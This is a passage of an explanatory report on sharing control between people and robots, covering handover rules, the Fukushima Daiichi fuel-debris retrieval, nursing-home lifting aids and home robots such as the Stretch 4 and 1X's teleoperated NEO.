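When α is above one half and the robot commands a full turn in the wrong direction, the operator can't reverse it however hard she pushes. Whoever sets α, probably an engineer long before the accident, therefore decides how much she can correct the robot.

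An obvious improvement is to let α vary. The software can use a low value while its estimate of the goal is uncertain and a higher one when the evidence is strong, though this doesn't help if a confident estimate is wrong. It can also reduce α whenever the operator steers against it. But sometimes she does so because she can't see the doorpost, and reducing α then weakens the correction she needs.

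Letting go of the joystick normally stops an ordinary teleoperated robot, but a blended one keeps moving because of the software's share of the command, as the last row of the table shows. A blended robot therefore needs a stop control that bypasses the formula and sets u to zero.

### Handing over the controls

Switched control restricts α to 0 or 1, so either the person or the software drives. Chiou and colleagues cite an argument that variable autonomy ensures meaningful human control because its designers must decide who adjusts which parts of the autonomy, and how, why and when. "Ensures" is too strong, because designers must make these decisions but can make them badly.

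In the simplest arrangement, only the operator can trigger a handover, by pressing a button or moving the joystick. She decides based on what she sees, and the system cannot take control from her. But an overloaded operator may be too busy to notice that she needs help.

Software can also trigger the handover. It might take over when the radio link drops and drive the robot back to the last place with a signal. It might also compare the robot's progress with the expected progress on clear ground. If the robot has covered one metre in ten seconds instead of five, the operator may be struggling. But she may also have slowed down to read a radiation meter, and taking over would then at least disrupt her work. Software that is driving can hand control to the operator when the robot gets stuck or the software can't find a path.

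If both sides can trigger a handover, they can fight over the robot. Suppose the operator takes control at a doorway full of rubble and inches forward. The software detects slow progress and takes control back. She presses the button again, and a few seconds later the software responds to the same slow progress in the same way. To prevent this, the motors should accept driving commands from only one source at a time, and a fixed rule should decide which. Three possible rules are:

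- The operator's request always wins, and the software can't take over again until she releases control.
- The software can take over again, but only after a set delay, such as 30 seconds.
- The software can only propose a handover, and the operator has to accept it.

The last rule corresponds to level five on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer waits for approval. It protects the operator's authority but interrupts someone who may already be overloaded. The first rule is probably the best default for a robot near a radioactive source, except when the radio link is lost and the operator can't control the robot anyway. Under a separate rule for stopping, either side should normally be able to halt the robot, even while the other is driving.

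Transferring control also causes problems. If the robot is driving itself at half a metre per second and the operator takes over with her joystick centred, it will stop abruptly. Designers can make the robot slow down first, or move α from 1 to 0 over a couple of seconds so that a short period of blending smooths the switch. The screen also has to show who is driving, or the operator and the robot may each wait for the other to act. Even then, the operator needs time to get her bearings, which took 3 to 10 seconds in the bolting trial.

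### When supervisors step in

The tunnel experiment by Jiang and colleagues, in which novices intervened earliest, also tested whether the interventions worked. The participants were staff and doctoral students from Monash University and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Eleven were novices, eleven knew something about AI or robotics but not this simulator, and five were experienced, having used it for one to five years.

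The simulation of each tunnel stopped when the participant placed a waypoint. The researchers then continued it from there and compared how much of the tunnel the robot explored with how much an unaided robot explored.

Most participants, whatever their experience, put the waypoint close to the robot. Experienced participants pointed the robot away from the trouble, while the others often pointed it in a poor direction and caused detours. In one tunnel, novices and intermediates sent the robot into a narrow passage without recognising the danger.

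Robots explored significantly more after help from experienced or intermediate participants than they did alone. Help from novices made no significant difference on average, and sometimes made things worse. Only 19 people gave usable confidence ratings, but among them novices were the most confident, at 7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for experienced participants and 4.2 for intermediates. A manager choosing a supervisor shouldn't rely on how confident the candidates sound.

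The statistics probably overstate the strength of the evidence somewhat, because the analysis seems to treat the 108 runs as independent even though each person did four of them. The pattern is still believable, because the experienced participants knew how the robot tended to behave. One of them said afterwards that more patience might have made it unnecessary to intervene at all.

In one of the four tunnels, the robot did better without human help. It drove normally until late in the mission, then chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter, unexplored one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this.

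Afterwards, 25 of the 27 participants said they would help if the robot asked, and the other two had no preference. Most wanted the robot to ask, especially the novices, while experienced participants were more inclined to step in unprompted, though the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. There is a good case for combining requests from the robot with unprompted intervention. A robot pressed against a wall can detect that it isn't moving and call someone, as some driverless excavators do. But if it is exploring the wrong tunnel, nothing triggers a call, so a person has to spot the mistake. A supervisor who relied on calls alone would also be unfamiliar with the situation when one came.

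### Sampling melted fuel at Fukushima Daiichi

Three reactors melted down at the Fukushima Daiichi power station after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), has to remove the melted fuel, known as fuel debris. It began by trying to collect a few grams from Unit 2 for analysis.

For the first attempt, in 2024, TEPCO used a telescopic device with tongs at the end. According to Times Colonist's *A robot resumes mission to retrieve a piece of melted fuel*, workers on site would push it into the containment vessel with five pipes, each 1.5 metres long, and operators would then control it from a safer place. On 22 August, the crew was about to attach the first pipe when a final check showed it was the wrong one. They couldn't put the pipes in the right order within their time limit for radiation exposure, so the operation stopped.

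TEPCO's *Causes and Countermeasures for Suspension of Unit 2 PCV Fuel Debris Trial* (2024) traces the mistake to late July. Contractor workers were supposed to carry in all five pipes and then thread a cable through them in order. Radiation in the passage reached 4 millisieverts an hour. At that level, a worker would receive 20 millisieverts, a common limit for the average annual dose, in five hours. On 27 July, the workers approached their planned dose after moving pipes 2 to 5. In their hurry to leave, they wrongly reported that they had moved all five. Their work manager, from the main contractor, didn't go to check because of the radiation.

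The next day he told them to insert the cable. They saw only four pipes, assumed that pipe 1 was already in the device, and threaded the cable through those four. The manager then noticed that a pipe was missing and found it where the workers had left it. He took it for pipe 2 without reading its number. Because pipes 2, 3 and 4 have the same design, he thought it could safely go in just before pipe 5, which would also reduce his workers' exposure. It was actually pipe 1, which has a different design, and the final order was 2, 3, 4, 1, 5.

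TEPCO checked that the cable was in place but didn't check the order of the pipes. The operators in the remote room couldn't see the numbers on the pipes, and workers in full-face masks couldn't always read them. Training hadn't prepared anyone for pipes in the wrong order, because those in the mock-up were already in the right order. Jiji Press' *デブリ取り出し、来週にも再開 パイプ並び順、一度も確認せず* (2024) reports that TEPCO only learned of the departure from the plan when it investigated the halt, about a month later.

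No method of sharing control would have prevented this, since the error happened before anyone drove the robot. Remote operation still required people to carry pipes through a radioactive building, and the radiation gave each of them a reason to trust someone else's report. TEPCO said the main cause was its own failure to check. It promised direct checks, clearer markings and procedures that took account of what workers in protective suits can see, and said crews would stop if they couldn't confirm that a task had gone to plan. This last rule might have helped most in July, when the workers and their manager kept finding ways to continue.

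Once the pipes were in the correct order, the device passed the valve into the containment vessel on 10 September, according to TEPCO's *Commencement of the Unit 2 fuel debris trial retrieval* (2024). Then its cameras failed. Work restarted again at the end of October, according to ANS's *TEPCO restarts trial retrieval of Fukushima fuel debris* (2024). Before a second attempt in 2025, workers trained intensively in checking the order of the pipes, The Independent reported. The two attempts together retrieved about 0.9 grams of debris, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026).

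### The robotic arm in 2026

TEPCO has replaced the telescopic device with a robotic arm about 22 metres long and weighing 4.6 tonnes. IRID (2026), the research institute that developed the arm, says it has 18 axes of movement. TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2026) explains how the company's own operators control the arm from a remote room.

The robot arm has only 10 to 20 millimetres of clearance as it enters the vessel, so engineers wrote its movement programs in advance and tested them repeatedly in full-size mock-ups. An operator runs these programs with a mouse, rather than steering the arm by joystick, and checks joint angles, speed, camera pictures and a virtual model of the surroundings as the arm moves. Operators manually control a separate two-armed manipulator in the metal enclosure outside the vessel to change tools and cameras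 and pack the debris.

One operation combines programmed movement with teleoperation, and the choice for each task depends largely on how predictable it is. Engineers can rehearse the arm's path into the vessel, but not every repair. The programs are safe only if the virtual model matches the real interior, which is one reason collecting three-dimensional data comes before sampling.

The arm is easy to stop but may be hard to recover. Magnetic brakes hold its joints in position when the power is off, which keeps the heavy arm from sagging. During checks in July 2026, the brake on one joint failed to release. The arm was still outside the vessel, so TEPCO could plan to replace the motor. If a joint jammed inside the vessel, the arm could be left lying through the open valve.

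TEPCO's operators monitor the motors' electric current for signs of failure so that they can withdraw the arm before it breaks down. They have tested withdrawing it with every camera off, using the program and the virtual model. If the tip fails, they plan to cut it off and recover the rest, which would end the investigation. If the arm is stuck and the manipulator has also failed, they will consider cutting the arm away.

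The robot arm entered Unit 2 at Fukushima Daiichi on 2 October 2026, after four postponements, according to Iwaki Minpo's *福島第一原発２号機 新装置「ロボットアーム」で内部調査を開始* (2026). Its operators are to spend three to four months clearing obstacles and surveying the interior before taking a few grams of debris, which TEPCO expects to do by the end of March 2027.

TEPCO and the Japanese government are also considering AI-controlled robots. Kim (2026), in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입*, relays a report in the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei that they planned to set up a consortium before the end of 2026 to discuss using them for debris removal and other work at the plant. Candidates include survey drones and arms that cut and remove pipes. Large-scale debris removal is due to start at Unit 3 in the 2037 financial year, so there is time to test them. An AI-controlled arm could adapt to debris that doesn't match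 the model, but its handover rule would need to cover more than stopping the arm, because an operator who takes over when the arm is halfway through the opening still has to get it out.

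## Lifting and moving residents in nursing homes

A lift in a nursing home can also stop halfway through moving a resident. Caregivers call the move from bed to wheelchair, or from wheelchair to toilet, a transfer. In the Japanese home where the researcher James Wright did fieldwork, a resident who couldn't stand needed about eight transfers a day, and most of the staff had back pain. *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) cites a government survey in which 14.3% of people who had left care jobs gave lower back pain as the reason.

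Protecting caregivers' backs is a good reason to buy a lifting machine. The evidence that the machine also saves them time is much weaker.

### ROBEAR and the Hug

In 2015, the Japanese research institute RIKEN and the company Sumitomo Riko presented ROBEAR, an experimental robot with a bear's face. It could lift a patient from a bed into a wheelchair, or help up a patient who could stand, as Siegel (2015) reported in *Japan introduces Robear*. A robot that holds a person in its arms needs powerful motors and a wide, heavy base so it doesn't tip over. ROBEAR weighed 140 kg and was 80 cm wide, too wide for a typical 60 cm doorway, as Benallegue, Lorthioir and colleagues (2024) point out in *Humanoid Robot RHP Friends*. ROBEAR never got past the prototype stage, according to FWF, the Austrian Science Fund.

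The Hug, a lift made by the Japanese company Fuji, is much simpler. The version Benallegue's team used has one motor and can lift a person weighing up to 100 kg. Its wheels have no motor, so somebody has to push it.

With a Hug, as with other lifts, the caregiver normally decides when to move the resident, and first has to fetch the machine from wherever the last user left it.

The caregiver then helps the resident to sit on the edge of the bed and wheels the Hug up to her. The resident has to lean forward onto it, so she can refuse the lift by sitting back, provided the caregiver treats that as a refusal. If she has dementia, the caregiver may not be able to tell whether she is refusing or hasn't understood.

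The caregiver starts the motor to raise the resident off the bed, then turns the Hug by hand, pushes it to the wheelchair and lowers her into the seat. The caregiver normally holds the control, so the resident has to call out if she wants the motor to stop.

Software decides almost nothing here, so "robot" is a generous word for the Hug.

### RHP Friends

Kawasaki Heavy Industries and research institutes from Japan and France built RHP Friends, a humanoid robot that can push a Hug transfer aid in place of a caregiver. It is 1.68 metres tall and weighs 54 kg. It can be smaller than ROBEAR because the Hug carries the patient.

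The team demonstrated a transfer three times a day at a robot exhibition in Tokyo in late 2023. It went like this:

1. The robot walked to the bed, pushing the empty Hug, and stopped in front of the person sitting there.
2. A wireless command raised the Hug, and the person with it.
3. The robot stepped backwards, turned, and pushed the loaded Hug up to the wheelchair.
4. Another wireless command lowered the person into the seat.

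During the third step, the person on the Hug blocked most of the robot's view. The robot instead worked out its position relative to the bed by matching images from a wide-angle depth camera to a simple three-dimensional model of a bed. The wheelchair's expected position was also relative to the bed, so the robot might not have detected the change if a visitor had nudged the chair aside during the lift.

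Engineers had decided in advance much of what a caregiver judges by feel. They measured how hard the robot had to push with different people on board. They planned the route as separate straight stretches and turns, at a steady speed, so that the passenger wouldn't feel sudden or sideways acceleration. They also fitted an extra handrail, because the robot's arm might otherwise have touched the passenger's face when it let go. A caregiver can also adjust to a resident's condition that day, for example by slowing down for someone with a sore hip.

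Once in the wheelchair, the person asked for help with a light that wasn't working, and a human operator took over. The operator wore a headset that showed the view from the robot's cameras, and steered its arms with hand controllers and motion trackers. The robot opened a breaker box and reset the switch. Benallegue and colleagues say that switching between the two modes takes seconds. They assume that either the patient, for example by voice, or someone monitoring the home through cameras will request the switch. They suggest that software might later recognise unusual situations and alert an operator, who could be working from home.

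The software moved the frail person, while a human operator dealt with the fuse box. The team divided the work this way because transfers are routine and electrical faults are unusual, which makes sense as engineering. A care home might well want the opposite, since a mistake with a breaker is easier to correct than a hip injury. The exhibition scenario didn't include the hard case for this design, in which a transfer goes wrong partway through and an operator has to take over while the resident is off the ground.

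The demonstration shows that the parts can work together, but it shows little about how reliably they would work in a nursing home. The team ran the teleoperated part on only two of the four days because it was worried about reliability. It also lowered the breaker box so that the robot wouldn't need a stepladder. The bed-tracking program ran on a separate computer, and phones carried by up to 200 spectators may have interfered with its wifi link until the team moved an access point. A nursing home has fewer spectators, but losing the wifi while moving a resident to a wheelchair would be a serious problem. Software has improved since 2023, and some of these problems are probably easier to solve now.

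### E-BAR

A robot from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gives the person being lifted much more control. Bolli and Asada's *Elderly Bodily Assistance Robot (E-BAR)* describes a heavy wheeled base with a padded, U-shaped fork that reaches around the user from behind. The user can hold the fork's handles or rest her forearms or armpits on it. The robot has no harness and is open at the front, so she can step out whenever she is steady enough.

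In the tests, users controlled the robot with a wireless joystick, and everyone learned to drive it within a couple of minutes. To get up from a toilet, for example, a user can bring the fork under her arms, start the lift and push with her legs as much as she can. The robot supports the rest of her weight and can lift a person of about 80 kg on its own.

The fork takes about 45 seconds to rise from 46 cm to 137 cm, an average of 2 cm per second, which gives the user time to change her mind. The load can't push the motor-driven mechanism backwards, so the fork locks wherever it stops and a power cut shouldn't drop anyone. But a power cut could leave a user with weak legs waiting, half standing, until somebody came.

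Relying on the user's command works less well for E-BAR's other job, catching falls. Four airbags on the fork are meant to grip a falling person within a quarter of a second. Bolli and Asada cite research in which older people took 688 milliseconds on average from losing their balance to starting to fall. In that time, the user would have to realise what was happening and trigger the airbags with the joystick. Bolli and Asada want to automate the trigger, and they are right to, because a fall leaves too little time for a person to decide. In the trials, the airbags steadied the user but leaked a little, and the user slid down onto the fork.

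The evidence for E-BAR is thin. Three caregivers and four older people helped choose the situations to test, but the university's ethics rules kept older people out of the riskier tasks, so another adult did them. An adult participant rated the difficulty of the tasks at 1.83 out of 5 with the robot and 3.17 without it.

Bolli and Asada designed E-BAR for people who still have a fair amount of muscle strength. Many nursing-home residents don't, and some couldn't operate the joystick. A caregiver would then have to operate it, and the resident would again have to call out to the caregiver. According to MIT News' *Eldercare robot helps people sit and stand*, the team also plans versions that follow and physically assist a user autonomously. Users would need to know what such a robot was about to do, and those in the trials had already asked for lights to show which way it would move.

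### What older people and caregivers want

Older people in Japan seem to like the idea of robotic help with moving. Bertrand Achou and colleagues surveyed 4,314 Japanese people aged 55 to 75 online, according to their paper's abstract, reprinted in *Do the elderly prefer robotic care?* (Cowen, 2026). Each respondent chose between two otherwise identical nursing homes. In one, people provided all the care. In the other, robots and information technology provided a substantial share of one randomly assigned kind of care: communication, monitoring or help with mobility.

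Sixty-five percent of respondents chose the home with robots. Acceptance was highest for mobility help, lower for monitoring and lowest for communication. On average, respondents were willing to pay 8% more than the typical nursing-home fee for a home with robots. Many Japanese homes couldn't charge the extra, because the government fixes prices for publicly covered long-term care.

The respondents were 55 to 75 years old and took the survey online. Most didn't live in a nursing home and had to imagine it. The homes in the survey were also "otherwise identical", which leaves out most of what caregivers and managers argue about, such as whether a machine makes residents wait longer. Choosing a home that has a lift is also different from agreeing to use it on a particular morning. The result supports offering the machines, but it doesn't show how residents would feel about them after a month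 of transfers.

People who already knew about care robots were more willing to accept and pay for them. Learning about the robots may have made them more willing, or people who like robots may read more about them.

A much smaller Korean survey is less encouraging about touch. According to The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026), 31.7% of 104 people aged 65 or over living outside institutions worried about robots touching their bodies, and 41.3% expected robots to be difficult to use. Among 115 nursing-home workers, however, moving and transferring people was the most burdensome task and the one for which they most wanted such technology.

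Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, showed 298 health workers in the United States, Mexico and Chile videos of four kinds of robot. The robots delivered supplies, helped patients into bed, measured vital signs, or helped patients walk and stand. For the robot that helps patients into bed, the workers were judging ROBEAR, which no nursing home could buy.

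The health workers liked all four kinds of robot. Robots that help patients into bed averaged about 5.5 out of 7 overall in the United States and 6.1 in Mexico and Chile. But the workers expected them to be somewhat less useful than the delivery and vital-signs robots, and rated them lower on ethics than the delivery and walking robots. These differences were a third of a point or less, but they suggest a distinction between helping someone walk, which leaves her doing the moving, and lifting her into bed. The Japanese survey's category of "mobility assistance" could hide that distinction.

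In the comments, one worker wrote that the bed robot "still has to be watched" and moves a little slowly, which could lose time in a place with many patients. Others wanted staff to be able to intervene at any point. One asked whether the nurse, the hospital or the manufacturer would be responsible if the robot malfunctioned during a transfer.

The worker who objected to watching the robot had a good point. If a caregiver has to stand beside it throughout, the robot protects her back but doesn't free her for other work. If she left the room, though, nobody would notice a resident's trapped arm.

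### A trial in a Japanese nursing home

In *Relatives and Robots*, a conversation with Jason Danely, James Wright describes spending seven months in a Japanese care home that tried the Hug, along with a robotic seal called Paro and a humanoid called Pepper. He observed how the staff worked before the robots came, how the robots were introduced, and what happened after they left. He says the home's attempts to adopt them failed.

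The caregivers kept nearly all control over the Hug, but many of them still didn't want the robot. In an interview quoted by Asian Robotics Review, Wright said they "wanted to care with their own hands". They thought it disrespectful to move their elders the way a forklift moves goods. He found that lifting was part of a style of care, full of touch and joking, that gave staff and residents peace of mind.

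Touch also has a practical use. A caregiver with her arms around a resident can feel that the resident has gone stiff or is about to faint. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the caregiver's hands help the transfer track the resident's condition. A lift with one motor has nothing comparable to those hands.

Time was another problem. FWF says that the Hug failed tests in Japanese nursing homes because it was slow to use and awkward to manoeuvre, and because many residents found the lift uncomfortable. If fetching and positioning the machine added three minutes to each transfer, ten residents who each needed eight transfers a day would require four extra hours of work a day.

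Laura Vogel, who studies care technology at the technical university TU Wien, told FWF that nurses may have to put a machine away after use and have less time for care as a result. Other robots also need someone to look after them. A columnist for the Taipei Times (2026) watched Pepper lead an exercise class in a care facility while a handler beside it did the same movements.

Formally, the director of a nursing home decides whether it uses a lifting machine. But in a home like the one Wright studied, the caregivers also decide at each transfer, because anyone who dislikes the machine can leave it unused and lift by hand. The director eventually concluded that none of the three robots had saved enough work, a view his staff had probably reached sooner about the Hug.

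In Britain, regulations from 1992 require employers to avoid or reduce manual lifting that could injure staff, and the nurses' union there says that nobody should routinely lift patients by hand. Such regulations move the decision about whether to lift by hand from the caregiver to the employer. There is a decent case for this, because a caregiver who lifts by hand out of respect may injure her back and leave the job, and the residents then lose her care.

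The staff may also have been wrong about what residents find disrespectful. Achou's respondents accepted robots most readily for mobility, which Wright's caregivers wanted to handle themselves. But those respondents were judging a description, while the residents who found the Hug uncomfortable had used it. It would be sensible to ask each resident after she has tried the robot. Wright said that some engineers who visited the care home didn't talk to the residents at all.

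### Staffing and the case for adoption

The main argument governments and managers make for using machines is that there may be nobody to do the lifting. According to official projections, Japan will be short 570,000 care workers by 2040. A resident might prefer a kind caregiver to a machine, but the machine becomes much more appealing if the caregiver is an hour away.

Japanese politicians have put a lot of faith in care robots. In a 2006 interview with Vogt and Koenig, a legislator from the governing party insisted that robots and information technology would prevent any labor shortage, so Japan wouldn't need migrant workers. In its 2015 robot strategy, the government aimed to raise the share of people who wanted to use robots in giving care from 60% to 80%. A shortage still developed, and in 2019 Japan opened a new visa route for foreign workers, including caregivers.

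Low pay is part of the explanation. In 2017, care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour, when the average minimum wage was 902 yen. Lifts don't solve that problem, but homes don't seem to buy robots instead of raising pay. Of the homes with robots, 59% said they were trying to improve wages to keep staff, compared with 45% of other homes.

Eggleston and colleagues have made the most careful attempt to measure how robots affect staffing. They used a 2017 survey of 857 Japanese nursing homes, 26% of which had some kind of care robot. Homes that buy robots tend to be larger and may differ in other ways that affect staffing, so simply comparing homes with and without robots would be misleading.

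The researchers therefore used differences in subsidies. Some prefectures had begun to subsidise care robots, typically paying half the price up to 100,000 yen, or about $1,000. The number of robots they planned to subsidise in 2017 ranged from none to slightly more than one per nursing home. Homes in prefectures with more generous subsidies were more likely to have a robot. If the subsidies were related to local staffing only through their effect on robot use, then staffing differences that follow the subsidies reflect the robots' effect. The researchers checked that prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labour markets, which makes this assumption more believable but can't prove it.

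By this method, having a robot increased the number of care workers by about 28% and of nurses by about 39%. All of the increase was in temporary, part-time and other non-regular staff. Robots also made a home about 26 percentage points less likely to report trouble keeping staff.

The direction of these results is easier to believe than their size. About a third of the homes reported trouble keeping staff, so the estimate implies that robots nearly eliminate the problem. The raw difference between homes with and without robots was only two percentage points. Eggleston and colleagues suggest, in discussing staff numbers, that homes struggling to hire may be more likely to buy robots, which would hide the benefit in a simple comparison. That is plausible, but it means nearly all of the estimated effect depends on the subsidy method.

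The study also provides little information about lifting in particular. The most common robots were monitoring systems, which detect, for example, when a resident leaves her bed. Only 7.7% of homes had a transfer robot, and more than half of those had a kind that the caregiver wears. About 28 homes, or 3.3% of all homes, had one that stands on its own, like the Hug.

The survey also didn't record hours worked, so it can't show whether robots save time. A home with more part-time staff may have more hours of care, or the same hours split among more people. Stanford APARC's title, *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, is therefore stronger than the study supports. The researchers relied mainly on retention and nurse numbers to infer that quality hadn't suffered, and didn't measure how the residents fared.

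In January 2020, the same researchers surveyed more than 700 nursing-home managers, and 87.6% agreed that free-standing transfer robots reduce workers' physical burden. Managers don't do the lifting themselves and may have wanted to justify a purchase, but the claim fits what the machines are built to do.

Adoption also seems to have grown since Wright's fieldwork. Experience Life, reporting on a later study, says that roughly a quarter of Japanese nursing homes have transfer robots. It adds that homes with robots had lower quit rates but tended to hire fewer experienced full-time workers, which cut their wage bills. This will appeal to managers, but residents may be unhappy if the person supervising their lift is new to the job.

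Eggleston and her co-authors report in that later study that residents of homes with robots had fewer pressure sores and that staff restrained them less often. This is a correlation, and better-run homes may buy more robots. Still, it is evidence against the idea that the machines generally make care worse, and a future for lifting that is favorable to developers is plausible. A researcher writing in Asia Times expects aids for lifting, mobility and routine monitoring to be among the care technologies most likely to spread.

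The newest humanoids in Japanese nursing homes have started with easier work than lifting residents. Charm Care, which runs more than 100 private homes, has been testing a humanoid called cinnamon since July 2026. The robot can already patrol, according to its maker's press release, *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (APOC Wire, 2026), and the companies are now developing its response to nurse calls. A resident will press a button and say what she wants, and the robot will come to help. Residents will presumably still need a caregiver to help them out of bed.

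## Robots in private homes: residents, families and remote operators

A private home has no director to choose the equipment, and often no second caregiver to take over when a machine gets stuck. A resident or relative has to decide to bring in a robot, and a person or software has to control it. Researchers in New Hampshire had software control their robot. The company 1X offers to have one of its employees do it from California, and a German project gave the controls to care workers.

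### A Stretch robot in Durham

Brenda and Brian Marquis, who live in Durham, New Hampshire, couldn't find enough home care workers. Brian has dementia and a brain injury from a 2012 car crash. Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair, looks after him. She emailed Momotaz Begum, a computer scientist at the University of New Hampshire, to ask about robotic dogs. According to *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026), the couple ended up with a Stretch 4, which they call Robbie. It is a wheeled machine with a screen for a face and a telescoping gripper.

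Robbie leaves its charging station several times a day to remind Brian to eat, drink or take his medicine. It prompts him to wash only once he has gone into the bathroom. Before exercise, it asks him for a yes or no, and plays a video for him to follow if he says yes. The exercise routine is at level five on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and Brian, the care recipient, gives the approval. Robbie issues the reminders without asking for approval, but he can ignore them.

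The couple keep the robot's list of tasks on their wall, where both can read it. O'Brien doesn't say who proposed each task, but the university team usually asks what support a family wants and then adapts the software. *UNH’s Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* (Sanborn, 2025) describes pilots with five families, each lasting about six months. In one home, the robot reminded a man to go for a walk with his wife when the temperature rose above 65°F. Another family needed an alert because the husband, who was recovering from a broken hip, sometimes tried to get out of bed at night.

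The family's wishes therefore largely determine which jobs the robot does, while clocks and sensors trigger them. Software controls the robot's movements, and Sajay Arthanat, an occupational therapy professor on the project, calls the robots fully autonomous. Begum describes them as research prototypes that graduate students maintain. Physical help may still need a human operator at times. At a demonstration at the university in April 2026, an engineer operated a robot to bring a colleague a drink.

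One participant in the pilots liked the idea of a daily reminder to wear suitable shoes for his walk, but found it intrusive in practice because he already knew how to choose his shoes. Jing Wang, the nursing researcher who studies the project's ethics, understood this as a complaint about his independence. She said researchers and participants decide together whether a household uses the robot and for which tasks. Sanborn doesn't say what happened to the reminder, but deleting it was the obvious solution.

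The resident could judge the reminder only by living with it, so agreement at the start of a trial isn't enough. A reminder about shoes is an easy case. If a man with dementia objects to a medicine reminder because he is sure he has already taken the pill, deleting the reminder could harm him, and his wife may want to keep it.

The software uses video to recognise people and what they are doing, and the team hasn't found a single solution to the privacy problem this raises. For families who don't want cameras, the researchers are exploring alternatives such as wearable devices. With a wristband, the robot could probably detect that Brian was in the kitchen, but not whether he had eaten his lunch. Reminders are more private than remote driving in one respect, because nobody has to watch the video while the robot works.

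Brian told O'Brien that the robot "just really kind of set me free almost". Brenda said it saved her hours of work a day. She used to order groceries online because she was afraid to leave Brian for long, and now she goes to the shop herself. This is one couple's experience, and they had gone looking for a robot, but it is a substantial change in their lives from a machine that mostly talks. Brian could still fall while Brenda is out, and a reminder would not help him then. The team has built safety alerts, but somebody has to be close enough to respond.

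The researchers plan a larger randomised trial with a standard set of tasks, but they had not announced what it would measure when Sanborn wrote about it. Two obvious candidates are caregivers' workload, which Begum says she aims to reduce, and cost. Caregivers told the team that help at home costs nearly $6,000 a month, so a Stretch 4, at nearly $30,000, costs about as much as five months of help. The trial should also count how many reminders people ask to have removed.

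Giving every family the same tasks will make the results easier to compare. But the pilots worked by fitting the tasks to each household, so the trial may test a worse robot than the one in Durham.

### A session in Expert Mode

1X's NEO is a humanoid robot about 5 feet 6 inches tall that weighs 66 pounds. The company began taking orders on 28 October 2025, at $20,000 to buy or $499 a month to rent. According to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), customers reserved 10,000 robots, a full year's production, within five days.

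1X promises that NEO will do simple chores by itself. For a chore it doesn't know, as Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025), in *NEO Home Robot*, explain, the owner can schedule a "1X Expert". Company statements and press reports suggest that a session is meant to go as follows:

1. The owner lists the chores in a phone app and picks a time. According to The Jerusalem Post, the owner also uses the app to decide when an operator may take control and for which tasks, and the operator needs the owner's approval.
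2. The owner can bar the robot from certain rooms and have the software blur people. The Robot Report mentions blurred faces, while The Jerusalem Post describes blurring whole figures.
3. At the agreed time, a 1X employee puts on a virtual reality headset and drives the robot with two hand controllers. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* places this employee at the company's California headquarters, seeing through the robot's cameras and hearing through its microphones.
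4. The robot's ears glow blue while the employee is connected.
5. The owner can end the session at any time.
6. 1X uses data from the work to train its software, unless the owner has opted out.

It isn't entirely clear how free owners are to opt out of sharing their data. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, told the Wall Street Journal that the company can't improve NEO without customers' data, and that anyone who buys the robot in 2026 is "okay with that social contract". Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that he described privacy as a scale, on which owners who share more get a more useful robot. But TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) quotes 1X's assurance that owners "can always opt out" of helping to improve NEO.

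Both statements could be true if opting out only makes the robot less capable. Opting out of training also can't stop the operator from seeing the home, because the operator has to see it to do chores such as loading the dishwasher. Opting out may also come too late for data 1X has already used. Kathleen McGee, a privacy lawyer, told TechRadar that it is "virtually impossible to completely unwind" a model's training on someone's data.

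### What reporters saw NEO do

1X's product page, *NEO*, describes the robot as working "autonomously by default". In its launch announcement, 1X promised that from the first day the robot would open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night. Børnich said NEO would do most things in the home autonomously when it shipped. But The Jerusalem Post reports that he admitted remote operators would do most of the work at first.

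Joanna Stern tried NEO for the Wall Street Journal before the launch and saw it do nothing autonomously. A person in a headset controlled it throughout. Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025) quotes her account, in which NEO took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly toppled over while closing a dishwasher. Daring Fireball said the product looked like "nothing but a scam". That was too harsh, since 1X had let a reporter see the operator and had told buyers about Expert Mode, but the demonstration did fall short of what 1X had promised.

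1X's product page also describes the Expert as someone who can "remotely supervise" the robot, but Stern saw someone operating it. The difference matters to the household because an operator has to look around the kitchen for as long as the chore takes, while a supervisor might only check a camera now and then. 1X also has to pay for all of the operator's time.

In January 2026, 1X announced a new AI model that it said let NEO generate and carry out actions in countless situations. Outside reports have been more cautious. OODA Loop's *1X NEO*, summarizing a report by the technology site Notebookcheck, notes that 1X had not specified which functions would work without human help at launch. In July, *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026) cited a Wired interview revealing that engineers had pre-programmed or remotely controlled some of the movements in NEO's demonstration videos. In late October, the Russian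 magazine Computerra (2026) still described NEO as a robot controlled by an operator in a headset.

Customers apparently hadn't received any robots by early November 2026. Børnich had told them in April that some would get theirs that year and others later, and that 1X's own staff were getting the robots first to test at home. On 3 November, Koetsier's *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (2026) still called NEO "upcoming". It described a video in which a NEO head without a body, a factory reject, found a film and played it on a television when someone asked. Employees were already using such heads to run their homes. Koetsier added that laundry and fetching drinks remain very hard for robots.

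1X has not published the share of chores that need an Expert. BGR suggested that anything longer than 30 seconds was probably too much for NEO alone. That estimate may be out of date, because robot software is improving quickly. But until somebody outside the company watches NEO do a load of laundry by itself, it is reasonable for buyers to assume that a person will be driving it for most real chores.

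### Care workers in the headset

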